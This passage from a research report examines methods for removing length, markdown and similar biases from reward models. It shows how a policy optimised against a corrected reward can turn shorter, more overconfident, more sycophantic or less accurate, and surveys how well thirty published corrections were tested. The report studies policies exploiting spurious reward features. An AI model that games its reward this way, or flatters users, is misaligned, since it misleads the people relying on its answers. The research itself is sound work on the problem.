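*SteerRM* targets the reward model's response to markdown by changing its internal activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Using 500 answers written both with and without markdown, it picks the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and sets them to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer. Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. For Tulu-3-8B-RM,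 hard accuracy rose by 10.3 points and overall accuracy by 1.6, while easy accuracy fell by 5.5. This is a better trade-off than the three-target reweighting achieved, although on a different model.

None of these corrections raises the substance margin much. The large-scale data curation behind Skywork-Reward-V2 is associated with a much bigger improvement. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in that series has about three times the margin of the reweighted Gemma model, although its style bonus is no smaller. Editing can still help a reward model trained on curated data. *BiasReducer* raised the hard accuracy of the series' 1.7-billion-parameter model from 60.0% to 66.9%.

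## What happens when a policy is optimised against the corrected reward

Most results so far for corrected reward models come from fixed sets of answer pairs. In use, a reward model scores a policy's own answers, and a correction that raises accuracy on test pairs may not improve those answers. The test answers usually come from other language models, and training moves the policy towards whatever the corrected reward favours, including kinds of answer absent from the test. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

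Features of an answer also tend to change together, so a correction for one can shift others. Lamparth and colleagues measured one such link in 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all the posters to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. Preference data show the opposite link, as noted earlier. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy on some prompts and discourage it on others.

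### Removing one feature's contribution

Lamparth and colleagues analyse corrections that target a single feature, such as length. In the simplest version, a developer takes a fixed test set and fits the reward as a weighted sum of several measured features plus a remainder. If g is the fitted weight for length, the correction is

corrected reward = original reward − g × length

On the same test set, the fitted weight for length is now exactly zero. That result was guaranteed, because the developer calculated g from the same answers. The other weights haven't changed, so the correction seems to have removed only the length bias on these answers.

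An invented example shows how the policy can still get worse. Suppose true reward depends only on quality, but the reward model's score is length + confidence + quality, with each feature measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. In the starting policy's answers, length correlates at −0.5 with confidence, because hedging adds words, and at +0.3 with quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

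If the features are normally distributed and the penalty coefficient β is 1, the best possible policy is easy to calculate. The length term raises average length by 1. It also lowers confidence by 0.5 and raises quality by 0.3, because both are correlated with length. Removing the term undoes all three changes.

| Reward used for training | Average length | Average confidence | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
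| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Length term removed | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The reward for confidence is the same in both rows. The length bonus in the original reward had kept the policy's answers less confident, and without it they become shorter, more confident and worse.

Now suppose the three features are uncorrelated in the test set. Removing the length term raises ranking accuracy there from 70% to 75%, because length only added noise to the comparison of quality. A developer looking at the test would conclude that the correction had worked.

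### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one optimised against the original reward and the other against the corrected one. They check whether the average true reward changed and whether any spurious feature changed other than the one the correction targeted.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
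|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The example above is a harmful substitution. In this table, "overcorrection" means any loss of true reward without a change in another spurious feature, which is broader than its meaning elsewhere in this report. The developer may have subtracted too much, or the feature may have been partly useful. Testing weaker corrections helps to distinguish these causes. If subtracting half as much improves the policy, the original correction was too strong. If every version makes the policy worse, weakening the correction won't solve the problem.

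The definition of "substitution" counts any change in another spurious feature, including a welcome one, although the word suggests that the policy has found a new feature to exploit. If length and confidence were positively correlated in the example, removing the length bonus would make the policy less confident, and this would still count as substitution if true reward did not rise. A developer therefore needs to know whether the feature increased or decreased, as well as whether the change was labelled substitution.

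The choice of test set can also change the outcome. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward that followed a curve as the targeted feature increased. Moving the test set's average for that feature by 1.5 standard deviations changed the fitted weight from 1.0 to −1.4. The correction caused a harmful substitution when the weight was 1.0, but improved true reward with a side effect when it was −1.4. The earlier finding that the effect of length levels off suggests that real rewards can curve in this way too.

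### What the two proofs establish

The first proof is about scores calculated from a fixed test set, such as ranking accuracy or the correlation between reward and length. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases that have the same test set, reward model, correction and true reward, and differ only in the starting policy. Changing how length correlates with the other features in the starting policy's answers gives similar cases for the invented example.

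| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Test accuracy rises from 70% to 75% in all four rows, because the test set doesn't depend on the starting policy. Every other score calculated from the test set is also the same in all four, so a developer can't use these scores to tell success from failure. More test pairs wouldn't help, nor would knowing the true reward of every test answer, because the missing information is about the policy.

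This proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. Test scores could still predict the outcome fairly well for the starting policies that developers use. The proof also relies on a test set that differs from the starting policy's own answers. If the test answers come from that policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the optimised policy's averages by weighting each answer in proportion to exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small, because a few high-scoring answers then get almost all the weight.

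The second proof shows that measuring the policies' own answers is enough to identify the outcome, because the outcomes in the table are defined by changes in average true reward and average features between the two policies. In practice, a developer needs a good measure of true reward and a complete list of spurious features, and a feature missing from the list can change unnoticed. Lamparth and colleagues accept that such a test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

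They recommend trying a corrected reward on at least two starting policies from different model families, using best-of-n or a short training run. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. They should also report the overall size of the scores before and after the correction, because a change in the policy might come from stronger or weaker optimisation rather than from removing the bias.

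### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a penalty for length:

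reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting, using different random seeds. At λ = 8, the penalty subtracted 8 points for every additional 100 tokens in an answer. The table compares the policies trained without a penalty (λ = 0) with those trained at λ = 8.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
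| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA consists of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words. The third row gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence carries no information about correctness. Neither accuracy on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU nor the rate at which the model gave in to users changed by more than chance would explain.

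Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. The reward model probably contributed, since it strongly favoured direct answers in the hedging test. That preference alone did not make the policy more confident in these runs, but a length penalty further increases the reward for dropping hedges.

Accuracy fell by 15 points while average confidence rose by only 4, so the shift in confidence may not explain the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers also leave less room to recall relevant facts before committing to a conclusion, which would hurt free-form answers more than multiple-choice ones. The result fits Lamparth and colleagues' definition of harmful substitution, as they say, but that definition requires only that both changes occur. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that doesn't penalise hedging would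 help show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the shift towards confidence.

The penalty also wasn't matched to any measured bias. This reward model already penalised padding in maths solutions, so a further 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens was likely to overcorrect. The experiment is good evidence that a crude length penalty can do harm that measuring length would not reveal, but weaker evidence about corrections that estimate the bias first.

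Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the length calibration by Huang and colleagues and found that it lowered best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate of the selected answers fell for two of the five reward models and rose for two others. The re-test did not track features such as confidence, so it can't show whether the failures were substitutions or overcorrections.

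### A survey of thirty corrections

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to establish success as they define it.

| Evidence about the resulting policy | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but the work did not track a stated list of other spurious features | 12 |
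| No measurement of the change in true reward | 13 |

Two of the five in the first row, the length calibration and the projection method of Fein and colleagues, are there because of the authors' own re-tests. The projection method still improved results for four of five reward models. (Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers.) None of the 30 works measured confidence in the policy's own answers, although a length correction could easily affect it.

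The survey shows that evidence is missing for 30 works, not that they failed. The 12 works in the second row did find better policies, and some may be clean successes. The standard is also demanding. It requires authors to name the spurious features in advance and measure them all, which few had reason to do before anyone had described the problem.

### Evidence that corrected rewards help

Several corrections lead to better answers. Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to give paraphrases similar scores. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the same language model. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned that language model on the selected answers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared the results, and the answers obtained with the paraphrase-trained reward model won up to 59% of the time.

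The corrected model had done worse on the original RewardBench pairs, so a developer choosing by that benchmark would have rejected it. In this case, the fixed benchmark underestimated the model. One limitation is that the judge was the same language model that wrote the paraphrases used in training. The corrected reward model may have learned to score that language model's style more highly, and the judge may also prefer that style. Wu and colleagues found that controlling for length didn't change the overall result, but they didn't report changes in confidence or sycophancy.

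The two methods that train on answers placed under unrelated prompts, RRM and CROME, have also led to better answers. A policy trained by DPO with RRM's rankings scored 8.31 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by a language model, compared with 7.27 for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.5%, up from 33.5%. CROME selected better answers in best-of-n tests of chat, safety and maths. These results measure quality, safety and correctness, and the adjusted win rate accounts for length, but none of them measures whether the answers became more confident or more flattering.

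Fein and colleagues tested their length projection with best-of-64 selection. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate rose for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of problems where the selected answer was correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The projection did better than the length calibration on both datasets.

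For the AlpacaEval test, they calculated the length direction from other AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from maths problems, because the source of the examples mattered for open-ended questions. The result shows that the correction works on new prompts of a similar kind. They report length correlation, win rate and accuracy for these tests, but no style features other than length.

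*BiasReducer* comes closest to the recommended kind of test. It used RM-Mistral-7B, with and without edits to its scoring layer, to train two small policies on Arena prompts with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged their answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Training reward | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
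| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training Qwen3-4B with the original reward made its answers 57 words longer but hardly any better. With the edited reward, they grew by only 11 words and quality was somewhat higher. For Llama-3.2-3B, the edited reward made no difference to quality, but the answers were shorter and less often wordy. The differences in sycophancy are less certain because they amount to about four answers in 100 for Qwen and eight for Llama.

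In best-of-n tests, the edited reward also selected fewer needlessly wordy answers. Their share was 6 to 15 percentage points lower across both policies and samples of 16, 64 and 256 answers, while average quality was similar or slightly higher. Each reward scored the same set of answers, so any difference came from the reward and not from chance in the sampling.

These results include sycophancy as well as length, but sycophancy is one of the seven attributes the method can edit, so its decrease may be an intended effect of the correction and not a sign that other features stayed the same. The judge was also told to check whether each answer expressed unsupported confidence, the feature closest to the one that changed under the length penalty, but *BiasReducer* gives no results for it in either test. The quality score offers some indirect reassurance because it was meant to take calibration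 into account. A large rise in false confidence should have lowered the score, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.
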